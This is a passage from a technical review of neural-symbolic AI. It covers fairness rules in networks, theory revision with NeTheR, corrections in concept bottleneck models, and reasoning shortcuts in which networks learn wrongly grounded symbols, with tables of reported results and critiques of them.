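The second experiment used three public datasets: Adult (predicting whether someone has a high income), German (credit risk) and COMPAS (whether a defendant will reoffend). The protected attribute was gender in the first two and race in COMPAS. These datasets don't record people's true quality, so Wagner and Garcez trained a network without fairness rules and used its outputs to rank people within each protected group. For gender, the five rules then linked the top fifth of women to the top fifth of men, the second fifth to the second fifth,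 and so on. This removes a bias that lowers all women's scores equally. But if the first network ranks women wrongly relative to each other, the rules will be based on that wrong ranking.

Before retraining, the rules scored below 0.5. The disparate impact ratio was at most 0.4 and the parity difference at least 0.03 on every dataset. After retraining, the networks passed the thresholds for both measures. Wagner and Garcez compared the retrained networks with a fair version of naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and with FNNC, a neural network with fairness terms in its loss. The retrained networks' accuracy was on average 7.1% higher than FNNC's. Wagner and Garcez took FNNC's results from its original paper, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gain.

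Greco and colleagues used the same three datasets and a single rule, requiring "everyone in the privileged group gets the positive outcome" to be exactly as true as "everyone in the unprivileged group gets the positive outcome". In the table, the ratio is disparate impact and the gap is the parity difference.

| Dataset | Accuracy without the rule | Accuracy with the rule | Ratio in the labels | Ratio with the rule | Gap in the labels | Gap with the rule |
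|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% | 82.3% | 0.362 | 0.949 | 0.200 | 0.012 |
| COMPAS | 63.1% | 64.3% | 0.805 | 0.957 | 0.095 | 0.020 |
| German | 67.5% | 69.9% | 0.907 | 0.966 | 0.067 | 0.021 |

Greco and colleagues repeat the six figures for the labels as the fairness of their unconstrained network. A trained network is very unlikely to match all six to three decimal places, so the size of the improvement over that network is uncertain. The final ratios are still close to 1 on all three datasets.

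Greco and colleagues point out that the labels in COMPAS and German already meet the 0.8 threshold. Meeting it on these datasets is therefore a weak test, and it is surprising that Wagner and Garcez's starting ratios were 0.4 or lower. The discrepancy may arise because the ratio depends on which outcome counts as positive. If a lender refuses 10% of women and 4% of men, the ratio is 0.94 for approvals but 0.4 for refusals.

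About 70% of the people in the German data are good credit risks, so always answering "good" would be about as accurate as the corrected network and perfectly fair by both measures. FNNC did better than Greco and colleagues' method on Adult, whereas Wagner and Garcez had reported beating FNNC on all three datasets. The settings also differed: Greco and colleagues got their best results with p = 1, but Wagner and Garcez used p = 5.

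More recently, Kestel and Kern (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Architectures for Algorithmic Fairness*, compared a logical rule with a standard statistical penalty under the same conditions. They trained a network to predict which low-income Americans have public health insurance, then trained it further to give the same prediction when a person's recorded race is switched. One version expressed this requirement as a rule in the style of Logic Tensor Networks, and the other used the penalty.

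| Network | Accuracy | Parity difference | Difference in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.1% | 0.130 | 0.091 |
| Trained on the logical rule | 79.2% | 0.088 | 0.045 |
| Trained with the ordinary penalty | 79.4% | 0.091 | 0.047 |

Both versions were fairer than the original, and Kestel and Kern found no notable difference between them. They think the advantage of logic is that a user can easily add another rule without working out a new formula for the loss. The evidence is still limited, as they know of only four neural-symbolic approaches designed explicitly to reduce bias.

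### When an added rule should help

Training a network on a rule does not necessarily improve it, even if the rule is true. Garcez and Odense ask when a true rule should help, starting from the fact that many different behaviours can fit the same training examples.

Suppose the fire alarm's training data cover only two cases: the siren sounds when there is smoke but no button press, and stays silent when there is neither. Four behaviours fit these examples. The third column gives made-up probabilities that training from random starting weights will reach each one. The last column shows what should happen if we add the rule "if there is smoke, the siren sounds".

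| The siren sounds if there is | Fits the new rule | Probability without the rule | Probability with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| smoke or a button press (correct) | yes | 0.3 | 0.375 |
| smoke | yes | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| smoke or a button press, but not both | no | 0.1 | 0 |
| smoke and no button press | no | 0.1 | 0 |

The rule excludes two behaviours, and the others keep their relative probabilities. Garcez and Odense state this as a condition on the learning algorithm:

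P(M | trained on L and L′) = P(M | trained on L, given that M satisfies L′)

M is a behaviour, L the training examples and L′ the new rule. The condition is that training on the rule has the same effect as training without it many times and discarding every network that breaks the rule. If this holds, adding a true rule divides the probability of the correct behaviour by the probability that a network trained without the rule would satisfy it. Here, the probability of the correct behaviour rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

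The gain therefore depends on how often training would otherwise break the rule. The rule "If someone presses the button, the siren sounds" excludes every behaviour in the table except the correct one, whose probability would rise to 1. Garcez and Odense add that networks seem to favour simple solutions, so the most valuable rules exclude simple wrong ones. One such wrong solution is "If there is snow, it is a wolf". Querying a network before writing rules for it is useful because the queries can reveal which wrong solution it has learned.

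Real loss functions can break the condition because a penalty not only excludes behaviours but also changes the slopes that training follows everywhere, including between behaviours that both satisfy the rule. In the example, the penalty might strengthen the connection from smoke so much that training ends at "smoke" nine times out of ten. The correct behaviour would then have a probability of at most 0.1, lower than without the rule. Garcez and Odense consider it very possible that a correct rule makes the right solution less likely in practice.

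Conversely, Wagner reports that logically redundant rules can improve a network's performance. Under the condition, these rules should have no effect, because they already follow from the rest of the knowledge base and so exclude nothing.

The condition also describes networks trained from random weights, but the correction loop starts from a network that has already learned the wrong behaviour. A few more training steps may move that network only to the nearest behaviour that satisfies the rule.

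### When rule and data conflict

So far the rule and the data have been compatible, but suppose the training set contains pictures of quaggas labelled "zebra". A simple loss for these pictures is (1 − z)² + λz², where z is their zebra score. The first term penalises departures from the label, and the second penalises breaking the rule, with a weight of λ. The loss is lowest at z = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, training moves the score towards 0.5, which satisfies neither the label nor the rule. With λ = 9, it moves the score towards 0.1. Because the final score depends on the user's choice of λ, it can't be used to tell whether the rule or the label was right.

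Fairness rules often conflict with labels. In the Adult data, the share of people with high incomes is 20 percentage points higher among men than among women, so a network that predicts high incomes equally often for both cannot match every label. Greco and colleagues varied the fairness rule's weight and found that a weight of about 2.7 made the predicted rates nearly equal, with little change in accuracy.

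This is less surprising given that a perfect network could equalise the rates by changing its answers for 20% of the smaller group. That group is at most half of all people, so at most 10% of all answers would be wrong. Equal rates are therefore compatible with an accuracy of at least 90%, well above the 82.3% that the network reached. A sufficiently accurate network would have to give up some accuracy to equalise the rates.

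### Side effects of retraining

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez warn that ordinary retraining often makes a network lose what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. When a network is trained on new rules, the old rules and examples stay in the knowledge base, so the objective still protects them. But the network can lose any ability that the knowledge base does not cover. If the knowledge base held only the quagga rule, GoogLeNet could lose accuracy on its other 999 classes without any effect on the satisfaction level.

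In the third round of Wagner's family tree experiment, adding rules about who is not an ancestor removed about 46 of the network's roughly 54 false pairs. As a side effect, the network stopped accepting four of the 46 true pairs, all of which it had accepted before.

That is a good trade-off, but it would not have been visible from the satisfaction level, which rose from 0.907 after the second round to 0.912 after the third. Wagner could count the lost answers only because the full family tree was known.

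In Kestel and Kern's experiment, two corrections with the same aim and nearly the same scores affected people differently. The ordinary penalty mainly changed predictions for the unprivileged group to match the privileged group's. The logical rule moved both groups' most common predictions towards each other. The developer's choice of loss might therefore change the decision for someone in the privileged group.

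A developer can check for such effects by running the old and new networks on the same large set of ordinary inputs and examining every answer that changed. Adding some of the old network's correct answers to the knowledge base would also make the retrained network more likely to keep them. Neither step requires new theory, but the quagga study reports no such comparison.

### From the training images to every image

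Kestel and Kern argue that Logic Tensor Networks raise the degree to which a rule holds but cannot guarantee that it holds fully. In their experiment, the logical rule also performed no better than an ordinary penalty. By contrast, *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes fairness rules in these networks as "satisfied by design" and as stronger than ordinary penalties.

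A high score does not guarantee that a network will always follow the rules. A score such as 0.94 leaves room for violations even among the images used to calculate it, and a network that scores 1 on those images could still classify a quagga in a new image as a zebra.

Testing on new images narrows the second gap. If the retrained network classifies none of 300 new pictures of brown striped horses as zebras, we can be 95% confident that it makes this mistake on less than 1% of such pictures. The estimate applies only to pictures from the same source. Checking a rule for every possible input is much harder, as Wurm's result on extracted rules showed.

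Developers can instead build a rule into the network's structure, so that it holds whatever the weights are. Garcez and Odense call this a hard encoding and give the softmax layer as an example. For the quagga rule, a final step could cap the zebra score at 1 − c, where c is again the truth value of the condition. Any image with c = 0.9, tested or not, would then have a zebra score of at most 0.1, and further training could not undo this.

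As with a fixed logical layer, the guarantee is only as reliable as the input truth values. If the stripe probe fails to detect the stripes on a quagga, c is low and the cap has no effect.

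## Correcting the rules instead of the weights

Capping the zebra score changes a step that comes after the network and leaves the network's weights unchanged. When a model keeps all its rules outside the network, as DeepProbLog does, people and programs can correct any of them this way.

### Small edits to a set of rules

Researchers call this theory revision, the "theory" being the set of rules. In *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, Mooney and Shavlik (2021) review the systems that they and others built for it, mostly in the 1990s. Those systems could delete a condition from a rule or add a new rule, so that a conclusion followed in more cases, or add a condition or delete a rule, so that it followed in fewer. The aim is to fit the examples while changing the rules as little as possible, because the original rules may hold knowledge that the examples don't cover.

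In the earlier example, training a network on a log of false alarms from cooking accidentally disabled the button. Suppose the alarm instead has two explicit rules, one for smoke and one for the button. Adding "and nobody is cooking" to the smoke rule stops the false alarms without changing the button rule. But deleting the smoke rule is also a single edit, and it fits the log equally well. To reject that deletion, we need examples of real fires or a person who reads the proposed edit.

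The early systems differed in how they found the faulty rule. RTLS flattened chains of rules into a single list of alternatives, revised the list, and translated the changes back. EITHER looked for facts that, if true, would have led the rules to the right answer, and then learned new rules to fill those gaps. MIS relied on a person's answers to its questions, while FORTE revised first-order rules without help and could debug simple programs written by students. Mooney and Shavlik report that revision improved the diagnosis of soybean diseases and that a system called RAPTURE used it to improve performance on data from MYCIN, an expert system for infectious diseases.

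The tutoring system ASSERT used rule revision in reverse, starting from correct rules about C++ and editing them until they reproduced a student's mistakes. The edits then described what the student had misunderstood. In a trial with 100 students, those who received feedback based on these edits did significantly better on a later test than those who received only basic instruction. Some of that gain may have come from receiving personal feedback of any kind.

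All these systems needed a suitable vocabulary. For example, a person can't add "and nobody is cooking" to a rule if the system has no symbol for cooking.

### NeTheR: adding a symbol that the rules lack

*Propositional Theory Revision through Neural Concept Invention* (Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called NeTheR. It can add either a known symbol or a "neural concept" to a formula. A neural concept is a new symbol whose value a neural network computes from the raw data.

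Their example is to find photographs of a bird or a fish taken by Alice or Bob, except that the animals in Alice's pictures must not be able to fly. The data record who took each picture and whether the animal has hollow bones or gills. An expert who knows that birds have hollow bones and fish have gills writes:

(Alice ∨ Bob) ∧ (HollowBones ∨ Gills)

This misses penguins, whose bones are not hollow, and ignores the exception for Alice. NeTheR might revise it to:

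((Alice ∧ ¬HollowBones) ∨ Bob) ∧ (HollowBones ∨ Gills ∨ N)

The added "¬HollowBones" excludes many flying animals from Alice's pictures. N is a neural concept that might learn to detect wings, which would include the penguins.

NeTheR makes one change at a time, as follows.

1. List the candidate changes. NeTheR can delete a symbol, or attach a known symbol or a neural concept to part of the formula with "and" or "or". The expert's formula has at most 20 candidates.
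2. For each part of the formula, find the examples that a change there could affect, by setting that part to true or false and seeing which answers change.
3. Score the candidates by F1. For a known symbol, NeTheR can calculate the score exactly. For a neural concept, it calculates the score if the new network got every affected example right, and the score if it got every one wrong.
4. Pick the candidate with the best balance of expected gain and risk.
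5. If the choice is a neural concept, train its network as part of the formula, leaving earlier networks unchanged. The examples have labels only for the final answer, not for the concept.
6. Keep the change if F1 improves on a separate validation set. Repeat until no candidate looks helpful or the number of edits reaches a limit.

Bocklandt and colleagues work through one such choice with ten pictures. The expert's formula accepts five, two of them wrongly, and misses three that it should accept, so its F1 is 0.55. The table shows four of the candidates.

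| Change | Pictures it could affect | Lowest F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "or Alice" to the part about bones and gills | 4 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Add "or N" to the part about bones and gills | 4 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Add "and not Gills" to Alice | 3 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Add "and N" to Alice | 3 | 0.40 | 0.67 |

To decide whether to gamble on the 0.86, NeTheR uses the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to weigh a return against its risk:

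S = (expected F1 − best F1 from a safe change) / standard deviation of F1

The expected F1 is αB + (1 − α)W, where B is the highest score, W the lowest, and α reflects how close earlier networks came to their best case. With α = 0.5, S is about −0.5, so NeTheR makes the safe change, "or Alice". With α = 0.8, S is about 0.1, so it trains a network instead. (Bocklandt and colleagues print −0.44 and 0.19, which do not quite match their formula but lead to the same choices.)

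The safe change raises F1 from 0.55 to 0.77, but it makes the formula accept every picture Alice took, regardless of what is in it. The score improves because four of the six pictures marked as hers happen to qualify. An expert can reject the new formula on reading it, but would find it much harder to spot a change to a network's weights that had the same effect.

### How well the revisions worked

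The experiments used nine public datasets with between 1,011 and 17,125 examples. None came with an imperfect set of rules, so Bocklandt and colleagues generated 24 random target formulas for each dataset and used them to label the examples. They then damaged each formula by removing some attributes from both the formula and the data. In a second experiment, NeTheR started from decision trees learned from the data. The table gives the average F1 before revision and the change afterwards.

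| Dataset | Damaged formula | Change | Learned tree | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House photos | 0.76 | +0.10 | 0.80 | +0.12 |
| Animals | 0.77 | +0.10 | 0.84 | +0.08 |
| Faces | 0.78 | +0.11 | 0.74 | +0.07 |
| Birds | 0.80 | +0.10 | 0.78 | +0.07 |
| Skin lesions | 0.77 | +0.07 | 0.81 | +0.05 |
| Everyday objects | 0.74 | +0.15 | 0.70 | +0.16 |
| Music | 0.74 | +0.08 | 0.78 | −0.03 |
| Artificial time series | 0.75 | +0.07 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
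| Starlight over time | 0.77 | +0.08 | 0.75 | −0.10 |

NeTheR could make at most one edit for each removal that had damaged the formula, and it stopped before reaching this limit in about two thirds of runs. It took about 22 minutes per problem, and over half of that time went to the first estimate of α.

Bocklandt and colleagues compared NeTheR with five alternatives. An ordinary network that used only the raw data did worse than the unrevised, damaged formula on seven of the nine datasets. Other methods attached two neural concepts to the whole formula or learned extra rules. In the first experiment, NeTheR gained the most on six datasets. In the second, it matched or beat the alternatives on the six image datasets but fell behind on the other three.

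Neural concepts explain much of this pattern. On images, where their networks built on a pretrained one, they raised F1 by 0.04 on average, compared with 0.02 for known symbols and 0.03 for deletions. On music and time series, where their networks were trained from scratch, they raised F1 by 0.14 on the validation set but lowered it by 0.07 on new examples. Gustav Šír, who reviewed the paper for a journal, concludes that most of the improvement comes from the symbolic edits and that the neural concepts are a fragile addition. This is true of the averages over all the data, but on images the neural concepts contributed more than either kind of symbolic edit.

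In an earlier review, Šír objected that the random target formulas favour NeTheR because they have the kind of structure it searches for. An additional test used real melanoma diagnoses instead, and revision raised a decision tree's score from 85.0 to 86.9, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

NeTheR can also raise a formula's score without recovering the missing knowledge. In one published example, the target formula accepts a bird if its legs are not iridescent, if its upper tail is orange, or if it has neither a notched tail nor broad wings. The damaged formula kept only the last alternative and scored 0.78. NeTheR added the alternative "it has a notched tail", along with a neural concept, and raised the score to 0.99, even though the target formula never accepts a bird for having a notched tail. The edit probably worked because few birds have iridescent legs, so the target formula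 accepts nearly all of them.

### Finding out what a neural concept means

Nobody specifies what NeTheR's networks should detect, so "wings" is only a guess about what N detects. In the ten-picture example, N would learn from the four pictures it could affect, three it should accept and one it should reject. Many properties besides wings could separate those three from the fourth.

Dumančić, Meert and Blockeel (2016) asked in *Theory reconstruction* that newly discovered concepts be explained in terms of observable ones. We could try this by extracting a decision tree that describes N using the known symbols, as TREPAN does for whole networks. But if those symbols described N well, edits using them could have achieved much of what N does. So the most useful neural concepts may be the hardest to define this way.

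Looking at examples is more promising. NeTheR already lists the pictures that N can affect, so a person can sort them by N's value and look for what those with the highest values have in common. The person can then test their guess on new pictures. A picture of a bat can help distinguish "wings" from "bird", while a penguin fits both. If N detects wings, the revised formula will accept Bob's pictures of bats.

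Bocklandt and colleagues acknowledge that they trade some interpretability for a more expressive formula. They suggest extra terms in the loss could push each concept towards a coherent property, but they have not tested this. For now, the revised formula shows exactly how N affects the answer, but not what N detects.

### Correcting a symbol while using the model

A user can also correct the symbols in a single case without changing the rules. Concept bottleneck models are designed to allow this. A network predicts concepts, such as "striped chest", and a simpler second stage computes the answer from them. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) gives the example of a network that predicts dots on unmarked skin. The user sets "dots" to 0, and the second stage recomputes the answer.

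Most evidence for such corrections comes from simulations that replace predicted concepts with the true ones. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), the proposed models became more accurate with each additional group of concepts corrected. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet and from 76.5% to 83.2% on photographs of birds. But the corrections on the bird photographs also changed 9.9% of the answers that had been right, making about one right answer wrong for every two wrong answers they fixed.

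Simulated users may also know more than real users would. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), adding one concept typical of the right class raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. A real user would have to know the right class to choose that concept.

Studies with people show smaller gains. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, asked 363 people to pick out fraudulent emails and 342 others to tell two species of sparrow apart. The model was right on 80% of the items. The table shows how often people were right with each kind of help.

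| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts that users could change | 83% | 83% |

Being able to change the concepts thus added almost nothing to seeing them. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. On the sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they changed something and 79% when they didn't, but they chose when to intervene, so the two groups of birds may have differed in difficulty. On the emails, whose concepts are vaguer (such as "time pressure"), accuracy showed no such difference. Even on the sparrows, people changed only 33% of the wrong concepts, whereas a simulation can correct them all.

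Still, these teams did better than either the model or people working alone, which is not typical. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* cites an analysis of 370 experiments in which human-AI teams did worse, on average, than the better of the person and the AI alone.

Correct concepts don't guarantee a correct answer either. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people with expertise in dermatology a model for diagnosing skin conditions. Seven of them made 93 changes to its concepts, but only 14 of these changed its diagnosis. Those who made changes were right 78.6% of the time and the others 78.0%. The changes often made the concepts more accurate, but the model's answers mostly didn't improve. Furby and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the concepts that people adjusted and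 those that affected the model's diagnoses. In such cases, the second stage needs correcting too.

A correction of this kind also applies to only one case. Marra and colleagues suggest training the model further on such corrections so that it does not repeat the mistake.

### Editing rules compared with retraining

The side effects of editing a rule are easier to predict than those of retraining. If we add "and nobody is cooking" to the smoke rule, the siren's behaviour changes only when there is smoke, someone is cooking and nobody presses the button. This follows from the rules for every possible input. After retraining, we have to test the network on a sample, which may not include the inputs whose answers changed. With a neural concept, the formula limits which cases the concept can affect, but we have to test what it does in those cases.

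An edit can have a large effect even when the effect is predictable. Adding "or Alice" to a rule takes two words and admits all her pictures. If other rules use the edited rule's conclusion, the edit affects them too, so a change to the smoke rule may also determine whether the doors unlock.

Undoing an edit is usually simple, because deleting the added condition restores the old rule exactly and leaves later edits to other rules in place. But removing an early neural concept may make a later one less useful, because NeTheR trains each new concept with the earlier ones in place. To undo retraining, developers have to go back to a saved copy of the weights, and they lose whatever the network has learned since.

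It is harder to compare how much training and data the two approaches need, because neither the NeTheR experiment nor the quagga one tested both ways of repairing the same fault. NeTheR can score a symbolic edit without any training, and *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* argues that small edits could make retraining less frequent in fields where the data keep changing, such as cybersecurity. Cutting the training data to a tenth lowered NeTheR's average F1 from 0.88 to 0.85 and an ordinary network's from 0.48 to 0.26. But that network had to learn the task from scratch, whereas the quagga correction took only five iterations on a network that was already trained.

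Editing also works only if the model uses the rules to make its predictions. If the rules only describe a network, as in the chest X-ray study, changing them does not change the network.

Editing a rule also cannot repair the network that supplies the symbols. If a smoke alarm's network classifies steam as smoke, an engineer could add an exception for bathrooms, but the alarm would then also miss real fires there. Retraining the network could enable it to distinguish steam from smoke.

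## When the learned symbols have the wrong meaning

Training can produce a model whose answers are all correct although its symbols have the wrong meanings. Researchers call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. It cannot be detected from the model's answers or its rules, whereas a smoke alarm whose network classifies steam as smoke gives false alarms that people notice.

### Right answers from swapped digits

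Suppose a network takes two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and outputs one symbol for each. A fixed rule then outputs "different" if exactly one symbol is 1, and "same" otherwise. The training examples label each pair as "same" or "different" but don't label the individual digits. The table shows what happens if the network learns to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

| Digits in the image | Network's symbols | Model's answer | Correct answer |
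|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | same | same |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | different | different |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | different | different |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | same | same |

Every answer is right and the model never breaks its rule, so training does not penalize the swap. More examples of the same kind would not help, because the table already covers every possible pair.

Extraction from this model might return the rule "if the first digit is 1 and the second is 0, the answer is 'different'". The rule agrees with the model's symbols and answers, so its fidelity is 100%. But when the image shows a 0 followed by a 1, the model's explanation is that the first digit is 1 and the second is 0, so anyone who relies on it without looking at the image will get both digits wrong.

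When a network has swapped the symbols for 0 and 1, a correction can do the opposite of what its author meant. If an engineer adds the rule "if both digits are 0, reject the image", the model will reject pairs of 1s and still accept pairs of 0s. Adding the rule to the loss could train the network to make the same mistake, because the loss would use the same swapped symbols.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) survey the problem in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* and give a more dangerous example. A self-driving car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its network can learn to read pedestrians as red lights, since the car has to stop for both. If developers reuse the network in an ambulance and add a rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

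Unlike in the Wordstar problem, the designers fix the encoding map in advance by naming the symbols, but training gives the symbols other meanings.

### Counting the possible shortcuts

In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) work out how many shortcuts a task allows. They assume the training examples contain no errors and cover every combination of the true concepts. A "reading" assigns a combination of symbols to each of these combinations, and it is optimal if applying the rules to the assigned symbols always gives the right answer.

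Let S be the number of combinations from which the rules derive a particular answer. The network can read each of these as any of the S combinations without changing the answer, which allows S^S readings. Multiplying over all the answers gives the total:

number of optimal readings = product of S^S over all answers

In the two-digit task, "same" and "different" each follow from two combinations, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 optimal readings. One is correct and the other 15 are shortcuts, including the swap and the reading that maps every equal pair to 0, 0 and every unequal pair to 0, 1.

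The correct reading is the only optimal one if each answer follows from a single combination, which is rare in practice. When the task is to tell whether three binary digits contain an odd number of 1s, there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 optimal readings. The researchers trained a DeepProbLog model on this task, and it learned a shortcut. A network can also divide its probability between several optimal readings, so there are infinitely many shortcuts.

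One possible remedy is to require that a second network be able to reconstruct the image from the symbols. Different combinations must then get different symbols, so S^S falls to S! (S × (S − 1) × … × 1). That leaves 4 readings for two digits and 576 for three. The swap is still one of the four because it loses no information.

The count also depends on the rules and the network's structure. The table applies the formula to four questions about two binary digits. In the last column, one network reads each digit separately, so a digit's symbol cannot depend on the other digit.

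| Question | Combinations behind each answer | Optimal readings, both digits read together | Optimal readings, each digit read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are they different? | 2, 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Is at least one of them a 1? | 3, 1 | 27 | 1 |
| What is their sum? | 1, 2, 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Which binary number do they form? | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

The driving rule has the same form as the second question, with "pedestrian" and "red light" in place of the two digits. A network that processes the whole street scene at once therefore has 26 shortcuts for these two concepts alone.

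Gaps in the training data allow further shortcuts. In their survey, Marconato and colleagues consider a network that learns to read digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and both sums would still be correct. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading, since the first fixes the value of 5 and the values of the other digits then follow.

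With even less information, the shortcut can be trivial. Marra and colleagues describe a model that is given images of three digits and has to satisfy only the rule that the first two add up to the third. The model can satisfy this rule by reading every digit as 0.

### Task scores beside concept scores

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) measured how often training leads to a shortcut, which a count of possible shortcuts does not show. They tested DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the semantic loss, a penalty that grows with the probability a network gives to symbols that break the rules. The tasks were the three-digit question above and the addition of two handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with every combination in the training data. They trained each kind of model until they had 30 that fitted the data almost perfectly. Between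 83% and 100% of these models had learned a shortcut, depending on the method and task.

When the models read each digit separately, none did. Reading the digits separately works for the three-digit question if the same network reads all three, because swapping 0 and 1 then makes every answer wrong. With two digits, the swap leaves every answer right, as the first table shows.

Reading the digits separately was not enough when the training data had gaps. In one experiment, the models saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with both digits even and eight with both odd. Another experiment used a few pairs and asked for their sum, their product or both. Each cell in the table gives the F1 score for the answers, then the F1 score for the digits, both out of 100. The "entropy term" is added to the loss to encourage the network to use all the symbols about equally often.

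| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs, sums only | 85.1, 0.1 | 99.3, 0.2 | 98.1, 0.3 |
| 16 pairs, with some digit labels | 84.9, 0.1 | 99.3, 21.5 | 98.1, 0.2 |
| 16 pairs, with some digit labels and the entropy term | 91.9, 88.0 | 99.4, 41.5 | 98.2, 98.6 |
| A few pairs, sum | 68.1, 0.0 | 99.5, 0.0 | 67.4, 0.0 |
| A few pairs, product | 100, 37.6 | 100, 76.1 | 98.1, 78.1 |
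| A few pairs, sum and product | 100, 99.8 | 100, 99.8 | 98.3, 98.3 |

Guessing among ten digits at random would score about 10, so scores near zero mean that the networks had learned consistent but wrong readings of the digits. Two of the three methods still got almost every sum right on the 16-pair task.

The researchers also used BDD-OIA, a collection of real driving scenes. The model must choose among four actions (move forward, stop, turn left, turn right) using 21 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether the road is clear.

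| Model | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With the entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| With concept labels and the entropy term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concepts learned from labels only | 64.8 | 60.3 |

Without concept labels, the model chose actions better but recognised concepts much worse. For some actions, it assigned the same combination of concepts to every scene. Shortcuts don't explain the whole shortfall, because a network trained only to recognise the concepts reached just 60.3. Some of the labels were also poor. In many scenes where the car could turn left, the annotators had marked the concepts needed to justify the turn as absent.

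### Labels, extra tasks and separate reading

Labelling the concepts directly is the most obvious remedy, but it can take many labels. In the formula, each labelled combination lowers the exponent of its answer by one. In the two-digit task, labelling the pair 0, 0 reduces the number of optimal readings from 16 to 8, and reducing it to one requires labels for all four pairs. With 21 yes-or-no concepts there are about two million combinations, though traffic rules exclude many of them. Separate reading greatly reduces the number of labels needed. In the two-digit task, it leaves only the correct reading and the swap, and a single image labelled "0" then rules out the swap.

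*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses prototypes to get more out of a few labels. A network turns each image into a list of numbers and averages the lists of the labelled examples of a concept to get that concept's prototype. It then assigns a new image a probability for each concept, based on the image's distance from each prototype. If the squared distances to two prototypes are 1 and 3, the probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Training adjusts the network to satisfy the rules and to place labelled images near the right prototype.

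With one labelled example per concept, the method raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 4 to 96 on a version of the even-and-odd sums, and from 25 to 94 on a task about shapes and colours. Its theory assumes that images of each concept form a separate cluster, which is less likely for busy street scenes than for single digits. Andolfi and Giunchiglia report improvements on the driving data too, but Marconato and colleagues' survey lists both prototypes and full concept labels as not preventing every shortcut there.

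Training on several tasks that share concepts worked very well in the experiment with sums and products, but the choice of tasks matters. In the survey's example, which uses the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), a network trained to predict the sum and whether the first digit is larger can still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Predicting the sum and the product instead would still allow the network to swap 4 with 5, since this changes neither result, although the survey states that only the correct reading remains. Adding the pair (4, 3) would rule out every incorrect reading. Each extra task also needs its own labels, and nobody has a general method for finding tasks that eliminate every shortcut.

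Reading digits separately needs no extra labels when each digit is already in its own image. In a street scene, someone has to mark each object first, or a detector has to find it, and the detector's errors enter the training data.

Sometimes developers can correct a symbol's meaning by adding a rule. In the driving task, they could add that a traffic light is never red and green at once. The network could then no longer read a pedestrian as a red light in scenes that also show a green light, provided the training data include such scenes. No comparable rule exists for addition, because changing the rules would change what addition means.

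### Reporting uncertainty about the symbols

If some shortcuts remain, a model can at least indicate which symbols they affect. For an image of a 1 followed by a 0, a suitable model would give probability 0.5 to the correct reading and 0.5 to the swapped one. Both readings give the answer "different", so the model can be certain of that answer even though it is uncertain about the digits.

Many neural-symbolic models cannot represent this state because they treat the symbols as independent given the image. Such a model can give each digit a 50% chance of being 1, but this puts 25% on each of the four combinations. Half of the probability falls on "same", which is wrong.

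The survey describes a method called bears that avoids this by training several networks, with a loss term that pushes them towards different shortcuts, and averaging their outputs. In the driving example, one network may classify pedestrians as red lights and another may classify red lights as pedestrians, but all of them recognise green lights. The average is then uncertain about pedestrians and red lights but confident about green lights. Five to ten networks are enough in practice, but this still multiplies the computation needed for training. A later method, NeSyDM, trains one network that fills in the symbols step by step, and matches or improves on bears.

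Neither method removes the shortcuts, but people who use the uncertainty to decide which concepts to label need fewer labels than with ordinary ways of choosing examples. If several networks disagree about pedestrians, at least some of them must be wrong. Low uncertainty is less informative, because networks that agree may all have learned the same shortcut.

### Finding shortcuts before training

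Shortcuts depend on the rules and the available data, so developers can look for them before training. A tool called countrss estimates how many shortcuts a task allows, assuming the network reads each object separately. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) instead check whether any exist. They write the rules as constraints on what each network output may mean and use a logic solver to search for an assignment of meanings other than the intended one.

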